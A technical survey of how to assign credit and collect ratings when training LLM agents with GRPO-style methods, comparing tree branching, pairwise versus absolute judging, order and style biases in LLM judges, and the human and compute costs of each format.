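Suppose plan A wins both rounds of a four-attempt tournament, which gives it an advantage of 1.34. The judge names the search for step-free hotels in both rounds and the opening-hours check only in the final. If later rounds are weighted moderately more, the hotel search gets an advantage of 2.68, the opening-hours check gets 2.18, and every other step in A keeps 1.34.

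An attempt with a negative advantage never receives the credit, so training still discourages plan D's early hotel search as much as its bad booking. A branch-point comparison could treat the two differently, because some continuations from just after the search might book a better hotel.

On Open-Travel, the travel-planning benchmark from the *ArenaRL* experiments, ArenaFlow won 55.4% of its comparisons with the stored attempts and ArenaRL won 35.9%. Both models trained without a supervised start, which may be why ArenaRL did worse than the 41.8% reported in its own paper. Step credit explains only part of the difference, because ArenaFlow also collects written strategies from winning attempts and adds the most useful ones to the agent's instructions. ArenaFlow's win rate was 48.6% without step credit and 41.2% without the strategies. Step credit therefore added about 7 points when the strategies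 were used, and perhaps 5 when they were not, based on the difference between 41.2% and ArenaRL's 35.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also asked three human experts to mark the pivotal steps in 200 comparisons. Measured against the experts' majority view, the judge's choices had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed steps and false alarms, of 79.5 out of 100. The judge evidently picks much the same steps as people do. But the judge and the experts both chose the steps after the fact, from two attempts that may have differed at every step. They did not see what would have happened if the winning attempt had skipped a step they marked as pivotal.

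### Whether raters can compare siblings

None of the systems described here has a person or a judge compare finished attempts that branch from the same point in an agent task. Tree-GRPO and its successors use branching with automatic rewards, while ArenaFlow uses a judge without branching. Agent Q, a 2024 system for web tasks, came closer by having a model rank possible next actions during a search, but those rankings are predictions about unfinished attempts.

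The variance argument doesn't settle whether such comparisons would work, because it covers luck in the outcomes but not the judge's errors. In the earlier example, the standard deviation among siblings is only 60% of that among separate attempts. If the judge's errors stayed the same size, they would matter more, and absolute scores would cluster even more tightly than they do for whole attempts. Comparing siblings helps only if the judge's errors shrink too. They plausibly would, since the judge has less to read and fewer differences to weigh, but this needs measuring.

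Researchers could use the trees they already build for question answering to test, with little extra work, whether a shared beginning makes attempts easier to compare. A judge would compare pairs of siblings and pairs of separate attempts without seeing the stored answer, and researchers would measure its accuracy on each kind of pair.

### Restoring the starting point

A fair comparison requires every sibling to start from the same state. For an agent that searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, as in most of Tree-GRPO's experiments, the developer only has to restore the text of the attempt so far. If the agent has edited files or run programs, the developer must also restore the environment. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose state it can save and reload. It runs one attempt to the end, reloads the state at chosen steps,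 and compares each new continuation with the average of its siblings. *Z-1* (2026), the Zioneer Robot Team's system for training robot policies, copies the state of a simulator.

Continuations are harder to compare on live websites. If the first sibling books the last accessible room, the second can't book it, and a difference in quality between their plans may reflect only which ran first. Prices can also change between runs, and an email sent to a hotel can't be taken back. A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent recorded pages or simulated bookings, but the agent may then learn habits that fail on the real sites.

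### Siblings that are too alike

The low variance among siblings can also leave the learner with nothing to learn from. In the example with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, four siblings with pass/fail rewards all get the same result 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for four separate attempts. A rater that grades quality might separate some of the tied siblings, but this gets harder the more they share.

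Siblings also give a less precise estimate of the policy's average success than independent attempts do. Under the formula for correlated samples in *SIPO*, eight attempts, four from each of two beginnings, are only about as informative as 2.7 independent ones. This is one reason to keep several trees per task. *Z-1* notes a related drawback in its branching variant, where groups are smaller, so fewer of them provide a signal. It compensates by training on larger batches.

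### What to do with the shared steps

When all the runs in a group share a beginning, *Z-1* leaves it out of the update. In its tasks, a robot arm first approaches an object and then grasps or moves it. One run carries out the approach, and the others start from a copy of the simulator saved at the end of it. Including the approach in the update would assign several different rewards to the same actions.

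Leaving the shared steps out of training loses little, because the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero and their effects on those steps would cancel if every step counted equally. But this means the shared steps don't improve, so *Z-1* uses the method where the model already performs them reliably. For other tasks it adds earlier branch points, so that only the steps shared by the whole group go untrained. The complete system raised average success over 24 simulated household tasks by 13.2 points to 80.6%, but the gain also reflects changes to the reward and to which parts of the model were trained.

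Trees with several branch points can give later steps too much weight. Suppose an attempt splits into three after step ten. If the update counts each step in the tree once, it includes three versions of step eleven but only one of step ten. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by dividing the weight among the branches, so each of the three gets a third. Tree-GRPO instead counts the shared steps once for every attempt that contains them.

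To measure the distortion, Lu and colleagues froze a small reasoning model and compared updates computed from trees with a reference computed from separate attempts. The relative bias was 0.125 without branching. With fifteen added continuations, it rose to 0.488 when every step counted equally, but stayed between 0.122 and 0.126 when they weighted the branches. The rewards were correct in both cases, so accurate ratings alone wouldn't have prevented the error.

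### Choosing where to branch

The weighting removes the bias only if the developer fixes the branch points before seeing what follows them. An alternative is most likely to help where an attempt seems to have gone wrong, but choosing branch points for that reason reintroduces some bias. Lu and colleagues accept this bias and deliberately return to states from which the policy could probably have done better, in order to find more of the rare successes that ordinary sampling misses. Across four language models, their method raised average accuracy on reasoning problems by between 0.7 and 2.3 points over PPO.

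Choosing branch points after the fact can also make siblings unequal. Many systems branch where the policy generated something to which it had assigned a low probability, keep that original continuation, and sample a new one beside it. This selects the original for being improbable, while the new one is an ordinary sample. Fu and colleagues found that the originals' advantages were on average 0.076 lower than those of their new siblings. The difference between two new siblings was less than 0.001.

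Some of this gap may be justified, since improbable steps may well be worse. But the tree also passes the results of both continuations back to the steps before the branch. If it averages them equally, the unusual original lowers the average by about 0.04, and the earlier steps get slightly less credit than they should. Even a perfect comparison of the two wouldn't remove this error, because it comes from which continuations are in the tree.

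Fu and colleagues sample two new siblings at each chosen point, adjust the originals' values according to how strongly the method had selected them, and keep the selection scores on a stable scale. The three changes together raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.0% to 46.6%. The value adjustment added only 0.4 points by itself but 1.8 on top of the other two changes. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

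*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer to choose branch points. After each step, it measures the probability the policy assigns to that answer, and it returns to steps that lowered this probability. The policy then generates several alternatives, and the method usually continues one that raises the probability. Because this selection favours promising continuations, the method gives them less weight when it averages the results. If one of two continuations from the same branch point doubled the answer's probability score and the other halved it, their weights would be 0.2 and 0.8.

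This corrects for how the method picked the new continuation. It seems to have the wrong effect on the original continuation, which is in the tree because its score was low and now gets extra weight for the same reason. Mukherjee and colleagues still report the best overall accuracy among the methods they compared, on seven question-answering benchmarks with three models. The method needs a stored answer both to find the branch points and to weight the results, so it can't be used to plan the Lisbon trip.

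## Which format makes raters more consistent

No rating format works well if the rater's answers are unreliable, even when the branch points are well chosen. Many researchers prefer pairwise comparison for this reason. *Who can we trust?* (2026), for instance, states that comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments. But consistency has several parts: repeatability, agreement between raters, freedom from cycles, and resistance to irrelevant features such as a confident tone or the order in which plans appear.

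A format can do well on some of these kinds of consistency and badly on others. Suppose a judge always picks whichever plan comes first, and the developer always presents the Lisbon plans in the order A, B, C, D. The verdicts never change, and a second judge with the same habit agrees with all of them. They also contain no cycles, since each plan beats every plan after it. Yet they depend entirely on the order of presentation, which is irrelevant to the plans' quality. Consistency is also of little use if the rater can't detect real differences, so the lower variance of Groupwise Ranking Reward didn't settle whether its signal was better.

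### How well people agree about agents' attempts

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, asked six people to compare 150 pairs of complete customer-service conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. Three people judged each pair on one criterion, which was friendliness, clarity or whether the agent resolved the problem. They had to pick one of the two conversations and say whether they were certain, leaning or guessing.

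Two annotators agreed 67.6% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 51% of the pairs, compared with 50% and 25% for random choices. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.35. It was 0.45 in one panel of three and 0.24 in the other, but the panels judged different pairs, so either the people or the pairs could explain the gap.

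Stated confidence helped identify reliable answers. Alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators said they were certain and 0.27 on the rest. But when two annotators both said they were certain, they chose different sides about 22% of the time.

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) allowed ties and asked annotators a narrower question. They compared pairs of successful attempts by agents that book car rides, judging only which agent took fewer avoidable detours, and were told to ignore tone and politeness. In a check that focused on differences in the agents' messages to the user, two people agreed on all 17 pairs. On 23 pairs that differed only in the number of tool calls, they agreed 78.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66.

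In 22 pairs of this kind that had a winner, annotators favoured the attempt with fewer tool calls 11 times and the one with more calls 11 times, so they weren't simply counting calls. An extra call can be a wasted search or a useful check that the car suits the passenger, and the annotators seem to have judged what the calls were for.

Kappa in *RideWay* is almost twice alpha in *PADMÉ*, but the raters, attempts and questions all differed, so this doesn't show that allowing ties improves agreement. *RideWay*'s agreement figures come from just 40 pairs, and most of its other pairs have a single vote. Han and colleagues had people sort groups of eight attempts into four levels of efficiency, but each attempt got only one label, so agreement can't be measured. Neither *RideWay* nor *PADMÉ* also had people score the attempts one at a time, so the results don't show whether comparing is more reliable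 than scoring.

### Rating and comparing translations and words

Evidence on which format makes raters more consistent comes from machine translation, not agent tasks. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer et al., 2018) collected both five-point ratings and pairwise comparisons of translations, and reports rater consistency as Krippendorff's alpha.

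| Measure | Five-point ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after standardising each person's ratings | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Agreement with one's own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Comparing translations made people more consistent with themselves but hardly changed how much they agreed with one another. This may be because raters have stable but different priorities. A rater who cares most about fluency and one who cares most about accuracy will each make the same choice twice, but they will often choose different translations. Unless the same people did both tasks, some of the difference in self-consistency may also come from differences between the raters.

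Standardising the ratings helped because some people are stricter than others or use more of the scale. GRPO also removes the effect of a rater's strictness, but only if the same person scored the whole group. If a strict rater scores plan A and a lenient one scores plan D, the difference in strictness becomes part of the advantages. One person should therefore score the whole group, or the developer should standardise each person's scores first.

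*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports agreement of 0.51 for five-point ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, after filtering the data. For ratings, the researchers removed people who contradicted themselves, but for comparisons, they removed translations on which judgments varied widely. The figures show that filtering can help both formats, but they don't establish that ratings are inherently more reliable.

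Relative judgment did better in a study where people compared items in groups. In best–worst scaling, people see four items at a time and name the highest and the lowest. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared this method with ratings for measuring how positive or negative words and phrases are. They split each method's annotations in half, computed scores from each half, and measured how well the two sets of scores matched. With the same total number of annotations, the rank correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The advantage was clearest for phrases.

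Noise fell from roughly 5% of the variation in scores to 2%. Some of that drop may be due to how much information each answer gives, since naming the best and worst of four items settles five of the six pairs. Each half of the data had ten annotations for every term, whereas a plan in a training group may get only one.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared scores built from many answers, not the individual answers. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains why ordinary agreement is the wrong measure for best–worst scaling. When two words are almost equally intense, people should disagree about which is higher, and their disagreement correctly gives the words similar scores. The same reasoning applies to pairwise comparisons. If half of all raters prefer plan B to plan C, their low agreement suggests that the two plans are about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes a similar point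 about language models, which are inconsistent mostly on close pairs, as one would often expect even from a well-calibrated judge.

### Order bias

A judge comparing two attempts should prefer the same one regardless of their order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this on 1,120 pairs of answers, counting a judge as inconsistent if its preference changed when the answers were swapped. The inconsistency rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen 3 model and 76.2% for a small Llama 3 model.

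*Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives a way to tell order bias from chance. Suppose a judge has no order bias and picks its preferred attempt with probability $p$ each time. The two presentations then produce different winners with probability

$$2p(1-p) \leq 0.5.$$

If the judge instead ignores the content and picks whichever attempt comes first with probability $q$, the probability is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 \geq 0.5.$$

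A rate above 50% therefore indicates order bias, while a lower rate could come from either source. In *Who Judges Matters*, one Gemma model chose the first position about 88% of the time, which by this formula would reverse the winner 79% of the time.

Allowing ties changes the limit on how often noise alone can produce conflicts. *mimeo* (2026) points out that chance agreement then depends on how often the judge uses each answer. With three possible answers, noise can produce conflicts up to two-thirds of the time, so the small Llama model's 76.2% conflict rate is too high to be noise, with or without ties.

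The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on the same collection of summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs, GPT-4o mini on 329 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 908. Haiku picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on only one. A developer therefore can't correct all judges by assuming they favour the first option.

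Order bias may be weaker when judges compare complete agent attempts. *AgentLens* (2026) swapped the order in which a judge read two coding agents' attempts and found only small changes in the average scores. But shifts in opposite directions on individual tasks can cancel out in an average, and the rewards in a training group depend on individual verdicts.

A judge that is almost unaffected by order can still be biased towards writing like its own, and swapping the order can't fix this. In *AgentLens*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same attempts by agents built on those two models and picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the agent from the other family.

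### When the two orders disagree

The usual correction for position bias is to ask the rater about each pair twice, once in each order. Neither attempt then benefits from its position, but the developer still has to decide what to do when the two answers conflict.

Suppose plan B leads plan C by 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, so an unbiased judge would choose B 73% of the time. If the actual judge adds 2 to the strength of whichever plan comes second, it chooses B 27% of the time when B comes first and 95% when B comes second. Its answers for the two orders conflict in 71% of cases. When they agree, they favour B 88% of the time.

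Counting a conflict as a tie gives each plan half a win. B's win rate then averages 61% over many repetitions. This correctly favours B, but the order bias still makes B's lead look smaller than it is, even though the bias no longer favours either plan.

Discarding the conflicts overstates B's lead, because B wins 88% of the remaining cases. *Who Judges Matters* reports a similar effect. Its estimate of how much judges favour their own model family was about three times as large when it included only pairs with the same winner in both orders. In a training group, discarding conflicts would also base attempts' win rates on different sets of opponents.

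A third method uses the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts and averages B's lead over both orders. The lead is −1 when B comes first and 3 when B comes second, so the average is 1, the correct value. This works exactly only if position shifts the lead by the same amount in both orders, and the developer must be able to read the model's probabilities. Adding the scores from both orders, as *ArenaRL* does, relies on a similar assumption. An additional call to break the tie is less attractive because it must also put one plan first.

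Counting conflicts as ties is a reasonable default when only verdicts are available, but a single pair can still produce large advantages. Suppose five of the six Lisbon pairs end in conflict and the judge prefers B to C both times. The win rates are 0.5 for A and D, 0.67 for B and 0.33 for C. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small here, and gives B and C advantages of 1.41 and −1.41. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, would give them 0.17 and −0.17.

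### How a cycle enters the win rates

Comparing each pair in both orders doesn't prevent cycles. Suppose the judge correctly finds that A beats B, that B beats C and that all three beat D, but mistakenly prefers C to A. Plans A, B and C then form a cycle, and each wins two of its three comparisons. Their win rates are equal, so GRPO gives them the same advantage.

The next table shows this case and two other single mistakes. The error is the mean squared difference between the resulting advantages and the GRPO advantages computed from the plans' true qualities.

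| Mistake | Cycles | A | B | C | D | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | 0.17 |
| C beats A | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.07 |
| D beats A | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.51 |
| D beats C | 0 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 1.00 |

The cycle among the three good plans has the same effect as ranking them as tied, so it brings the advantages closer to the correct ones. The most damaging mistake, preferring D to C, creates no cycle because the resulting order is coherent, though wrong. Counting cycles therefore catches some mistakes but is a poor measure of how much they harm training.

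Cycles matter more in an elimination tournament. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on the draw. When A and B meet first, A goes through and loses to C. When B and C meet first, B goes through and loses to A. Training then encourages the winning plan most, whereas comparing every pair would have left all three equal.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges break the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. On a collection of chatbot replies, a small Llama 3 model broke it in 10.8% of samples and a larger one in 7.6%. The study varied the order of the replies to reduce the effect of order bias.

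Random errors can also produce cycles, so these rates don't imply that the judges' preferences are circular. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. A Bradley–Terry judge comparing plans with strengths of 9, 8 and 7 would produce one in about 13%, despite having a single underlying order. To separate chance cycles from real ones, a developer can repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict, which tends to remove random errors but leaves real cycles in place. Real cycles can arise if the judge changes its criteria from pair to pair, for example by choosing A over B for its access, B over C for its checked opening hours and C over A for its easier days. Systems that write a new rubric for each pair may be especially prone to such cycles.

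*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simple count of transitivity violations gives the same weight to a judge that is certain C beats A as to one that gives A a 49% chance against C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites work in which ties accounted for 85–90% of the violations. Many of these may be harmless, because a judge that can't detect differences smaller than 0.15 could call A and B equal and B and C equal, but correctly prefer A to C.

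A group ranking contains no cycles, but a judge can still order the same two replies differently from one ranking to another. Tripathi and colleagues asked judges to rank replies A and B with a third reply, then replaced the third reply and asked again. When the third reply was listed last, A and B switched order in 10.5% of samples for the smaller Llama model and 7.1% for the larger. When it was listed first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Without a control that repeats the same ranking, it's unclear how much of the change came from the new reply and how much from ordinary noise.

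### Features that shouldn't matter

Pairwise comparison does worst in experiments that add an irrelevant feature to one of the replies. Tripathi and colleagues first recorded which of two chatbot replies each judge preferred. They then had the losing reply rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to keep its factual content unchanged, and asked the judges again. The rewritten reply overtook the other in about 35% of cases in pairwise comparison, but in only 9% when the judges scored each reply alone. The pattern was similar for all four open-weight judges and all three kinds of rewriting.

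The low rate for absolute scores could mean that the scores hardly respond to anything. Another of their experiments addresses this objection. They wrote requests with three formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs or certain required words, so that a program could count the rules a reply followed. They then compared a reply that followed every rule with replies that broke one, two or three. Both formats usually identified the better reply when the worse one was plainly worded. When the worse reply sounded assertive, pairwise comparison became much less accurate, especially if that reply broke only one or two rules, while absolute scoring was almost unaffected.

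They also tested pairs of replies that followed all the rules and differed only in style. The judges gave both replies the same absolute score in 85–93% of cases. In pairwise comparison, the judges declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, so allowing ties in the prompt is evidently not enough to make judges use them. But formatting rules suit absolute scoring unusually well, since a judge can check each rule without seeing another reply and give full marks to any reply that passes. The requirements for full marks are much less clear for a task like planning a trip to Lisbon.

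Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, earlier found that the better format depends on the replies being judged. They tested older judge models on ordinary chatbot replies and on adversarial pairs, in which the worse reply looks good but fails to follow the request. The table shows how often the judges matched human preferences, in percent.

| Judge | Ordinary, scored alone | Ordinary, compared | Adversarial, scored alone | Adversarial, compared |
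|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Every judge did better comparing ordinary replies than scoring them separately, but the reverse was true for adversarial replies. The drop from comparing them ranged from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points for GPT-4o, which suggests that more capable judges are less easily misled. Part of the reversal may come from how Jeong and colleagues calculated the absolute scores. They used the judge's grade itself for ordinary replies, but for adversarial pairs they averaged the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probabilities. Whole grades tie more often, which probably made absolute scoring look worse on ordinary replies.

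In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts examined, the judge's explanation correctly described the weakness of the worse reply, but the judge still chose that reply. In these cases, the judge gave the weakness too little weight.

Jeong and colleagues therefore had the judge critique each reply separately, then compare the two using both critiques. On adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as when it scored each reply alone, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 36.1% to 54.2%. On ordinary replies, it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by three points and barely changed GPT-4o's. In a training group, the judge could write one critique per attempt and reuse it in every comparison. This design seems promising for agents because a critique of plan D could record the missing lift before the judge sees how D's prose compares with A's.

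Judges also show irrelevant preferences in absolute scoring. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that most judges comparing an English answer with one in another language favoured English. They cite several studies in which judges scoring one answer at a time gave lower scores to answers in less widely used languages.

### Small differences or invented ones

When a judge gives two attempts nearly the same score but repeatedly prefers one of them when comparing them directly, the attempts may differ by too little to show up on the scale, or the judge may be inventing a difference because it was asked to pick a winner.

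*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) argues for the second interpretation. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judged two good replies to each of 29 questions, comparing each pair 50 times in random order and scoring each reply 50 times. The mean scores of paired replies differed on average by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet both judges usually named a winner, and on average 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair.

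Instability varied by question. For both judges, more than a quarter of the questions got the same verdict in all 50 comparisons, while another 28% had more than a fifth of their verdicts go against the majority. The highest rate was 56%, which was possible only because the judges could also declare a tie, so these weren't strictly forced choices. Because the order varied, some of the changes in verdict may reflect order bias instead of chance.

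The small score gaps are weaker evidence of invention than they seem. Yagubyan found that neither model's replies scored higher over the whole set of questions, but this would also happen if each model gave the better reply half the time. A single score typically varied by about 0.6 points between repetitions, so if the replies in every pair had been equally good, the average gap between two means of 50 scores would have been about 0.10. The observed gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 suggest that the judges consistently scored some replies higher than others.

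The comparisons were also more repeatable than single scores would have been. With noise of 0.6 points, scoring each reply once and picking the higher would give the wrong order about 41% of the time for a gap of 0.19 and about 34% for a gap of 0.36, leaving ties aside. The comparison verdicts went against the majority only 13–14% of the time. Comparison therefore seems to detect a stable difference that single scores mostly miss, but repeating the comparisons can't show whether that difference is in quality or style.

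Greater repeatability can also be superficial, because a judge with no randomness can give the same arbitrary answer to a close question every time. Setting the judges' randomness to zero reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% and 7.9%. The two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions, and in a separate test, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

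The formats tend to fail in different ways when attempts are close. Chang and colleagues had 25 judges score 2,000 customer-service conversations one at a time, then checked whether the better conversation in each of 1,000 pairs got the higher score. The weakest judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordered only 37% of the pairs correctly, mostly because it gave both conversations the same score in 57% of them. When it did give different scores, it ordered about 85% of the pairs correctly, not far below the 89% of the most accurate judge, Claude Opus 5, though those pairs may have been the easier ones.

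Missing a real difference between attempts weakens the training signal, while seeing a difference that isn't there makes the signal wrong. Random errors of the second kind partly cancel over many groups, but a steady preference for confident plans trains the policy to write more confident plans. Repeatable mistakes are therefore worse for training than unstable verdicts, so resistance to irrelevant features should count for more than repeatability.

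Both interpretations are probably partly right. Comparison seems to make all differences more noticeable, whether or not they matter. That would explain why comparative judgments match human ones better on ordinary replies, where quality and polish often go together, and worse on adversarial pairs, where they conflict. It is hard to say which of these cases a training group resembles. Attempts by the same policy are usually similar in both style and quality, so there may be less irrelevant variation to mislead the judge, but there is also less real variation to detect.

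### A test with known quality gaps

To find out which effect is larger for agents, researchers would need attempts with known differences in quality. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes making them by damaging a copy of a good attempt. In the Lisbon task, one could remove the opening-hours check, move a museum visit to a Monday or replace the hotel with one that has no lift. *BabelJudge* also describes padding attempts with extra steps to test whether judges prefer the longer version.

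A useful test would combine the two kinds of change:

1. Researchers make copies of each attempt with no faults, one fault, two faults or three.
2. They add an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or harmless extra steps, to the better copy in some pairs, the worse copy in others, and one of two equally good copies in the rest.
3. The same raters score the copies alone, compare them in both orders and rank them in groups. They see the same material in every format and can always declare ties.
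4. The raters repeat each judgment, so that researchers can separate noise from stable preferences.

If comparison helps raters notice small real differences, their accuracy should rise faster with comparison than with absolute scores as the number of faults grows. When neither copy has a fault, they should declare ties or split evenly, even if one copy sounds more confident. If comparison instead leads raters to see differences that don't exist, they should consistently prefer the more confident of two equally good copies. The result may well be mixed, and then the most useful figure would be how many faults a confident tone can outweigh in each format. A format in which raters reliably catch a single fault but let tone outweigh two could be worse for training than a less sensitive one.

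Tripathi and colleagues' experiment with formatting rules already has this structure, but it covers only single replies and one kind of irrelevant feature. *PADMÉ* contains complete agent attempts, which Chang and colleagues produced by instructing agents to perform well, acceptably or badly on a given criterion. These instructions don't guarantee a real difference, and the human majority agreed with the intended order on only 73.3% of the pairs. Filtering the pairs with two judges raised this to 84.6%. But those judges compared the attempts in pairs, so using the filtered set to test rating formats against each other may favour pairwise comparison.

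Planted faults may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own. Researchers could therefore add a smaller set of unaltered attempts and collect enough human votes on each pair to estimate how close the two attempts are in quality.

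## What each format costs in human time and judge calls

Collecting enough human votes for such a test would take a long time, mainly because people take so long to read each attempt. A judge reads much faster, but it keeps no memory between calls, so it has to reread an attempt each time it appears in a new comparison. The same set of comparisons can therefore take little extra time for a person who has already read the attempts, but a lot of computation for a judge.

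### How long people take

In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists checked errors that a judge had flagged in agents' attempts. They could see the whole attempt, and decided whether each flagged step really contained an error and whether the judge had explained it properly. This took about 20 minutes per attempt for customer-service tasks and 30 for data-analysis code. They didn't have to look for errors the judge had missed, so a full assessment would probably take longer. *Counsel* also cites an estimate of about two hours to annotate an attempt at a software fix, for tasks that should take an experienced engineer about one hour.

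*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had three people label each of 1,128 attempts by agents that operate a computer through its screen. The annotators read every screenshot, thought and action, decided whether the attempt had succeeded, and recorded their reasons. They then graded the successful attempts for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the request, and classified the errors in the failed ones. The labelling and later reviews took roughly 800 hours. This averages at most about 14 minutes for each of the 3,384 labels, since the total includes the time senior reviewers spent on difficult cases.

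*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for recordings of people doing long computer tasks. The company that supplied the recordings put the first review at 1.7 hours per recording, although the average recording lasts about 12 minutes.

In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked experts to make pairwise comparisons, each between two sets of plans and code for evaluating the same agent. The experts chose the better set on each of five criteria and briefly justified each choice. Each case took them 68 minutes on average.

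These figures can't be used to rank the formats, because only the last one comes from comparisons, and those experts were comparing evaluation software, not attempts. Even for computer use, the estimates range from 14 minutes to 1.7 hours, probably because one project required more thorough review than the other.

### Why a second comparison may be cheap

The instructions that Zhou and colleagues gave their experts suggest that most of the 68 minutes were spent reading. They recommended 15–20 minutes for reviewing the agent and 20–30 minutes for each of the two sets of plans and code, for a total of 55–80 minutes. The midpoint of that range is 67.5 minutes, almost the same as the measured average. The instructions set aside no time for the verdicts.

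If reading takes most of the time, a person who has just compared plans A and B can compare A with C after reading only C. None of these studies timed such a repeat comparison, but Lù and colleagues timed something similar. Their annotators recorded two tasks with slightly different instructions, and the researchers then paired each recording with the other task's instruction to create a failure. Checking a recording against the swapped instruction and classifying the mistake took 15 minutes, about a seventh of the time the first review took. This may have been easy because the two instructions differed in only one important requirement. Returning to a recording isn't always quick, since a separate second-stage review took 1.2 hours.

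Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to read an attempt and two minutes to score it or to decide between two attempts. For a group of eight, the time depends mostly on who does the comparing:

| Arrangement | Reading | Deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person scores all eight | 160 minutes | 16 minutes | 2 h 56 min |
| One person reads all eight, then compares all pairs | 160 minutes | 56 minutes | 3 h 36 min |
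| A different person compares each pair | 1,120 minutes | 56 minutes | 19 h 36 min |

Comparing all pairs takes only 40 minutes longer than scoring if one person does all the work, but almost seven times as long if every pair goes to someone new. Using one person saves time only if that person remembers the attempts. Few people could remember eight thirty-step attempts in detail, and if rechecking them stretched each decision to ten minutes, one person would need more than seven hours. Written notes on each attempt would reduce the need to recheck.

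A person who scores eight attempts in a row also remembers the earlier ones, so the scores are not fully independent. But having one person read the whole group keeps differences in strictness between raters out of the advantages. Once that person has read every attempt, ranking them or making a few extra comparisons takes little more time than scoring them.

### How much a judge has to read

A judge has to reread an attempt in every call that includes it. If each attempt is $L$ tokens long, scoring $K$ attempts separately means reading each one once, for a total of $KL$ tokens. Comparing all pairs means reading each attempt $K-1$ times, for a total of $K(K-1)L$ tokens. A seeded bracket takes $2(K-1)$ comparisons of two attempts each, or $4(K-1)L$ tokens.

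The table gives the results for eight attempts. The last column uses an attempt length of 20,000 tokens.

| Format | Judge calls | Tokens read | Tokens read, both orders | One order, L = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 8L | not applicable | 160,000 |
| One group ranking | 1 | 8L in one prompt | not applicable | 160,000 |
| One anchor | 7 | 14L | 28L | 280,000 |
| Seeded bracket | 14 | 28L | 56L | 560,000 |
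| All pairs | 28 | 56L | 112L | 1,120,000 |

Comparing attempts with a shared anchor takes fewer calls than scoring each one separately, but nearly twice the reading. If L is the length of one attempt, judging sixteen attempts means reading 16L with separate scores, 60L with a seeded bracket and 240L with all pairs.

These totals exclude the instructions, which the judge rereads in every call, and the judge's output. They also assume one call per score. If each item of a five-item rubric gets its own call, scoring eight attempts takes 40L tokens, more than a seeded bracket in one order. Correcting a group ranking for order bias by placing each attempt in every position once takes eight calls, each containing all eight attempts. That adds up to 64L tokens, more than comparing all pairs in one order.

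The same number of tokens can also take more computation in one long prompt than in several short ones. A standard language model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and the computation for this grows with the square of the prompt's length. One prompt of 8L therefore takes eight times as much of this computation as eight prompts of L, and more than half as much as 28 prompts of 2L. The rest of the computation is proportional to length, so how much more computation a long prompt takes overall depends on the model and on L.

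### Ways to read less

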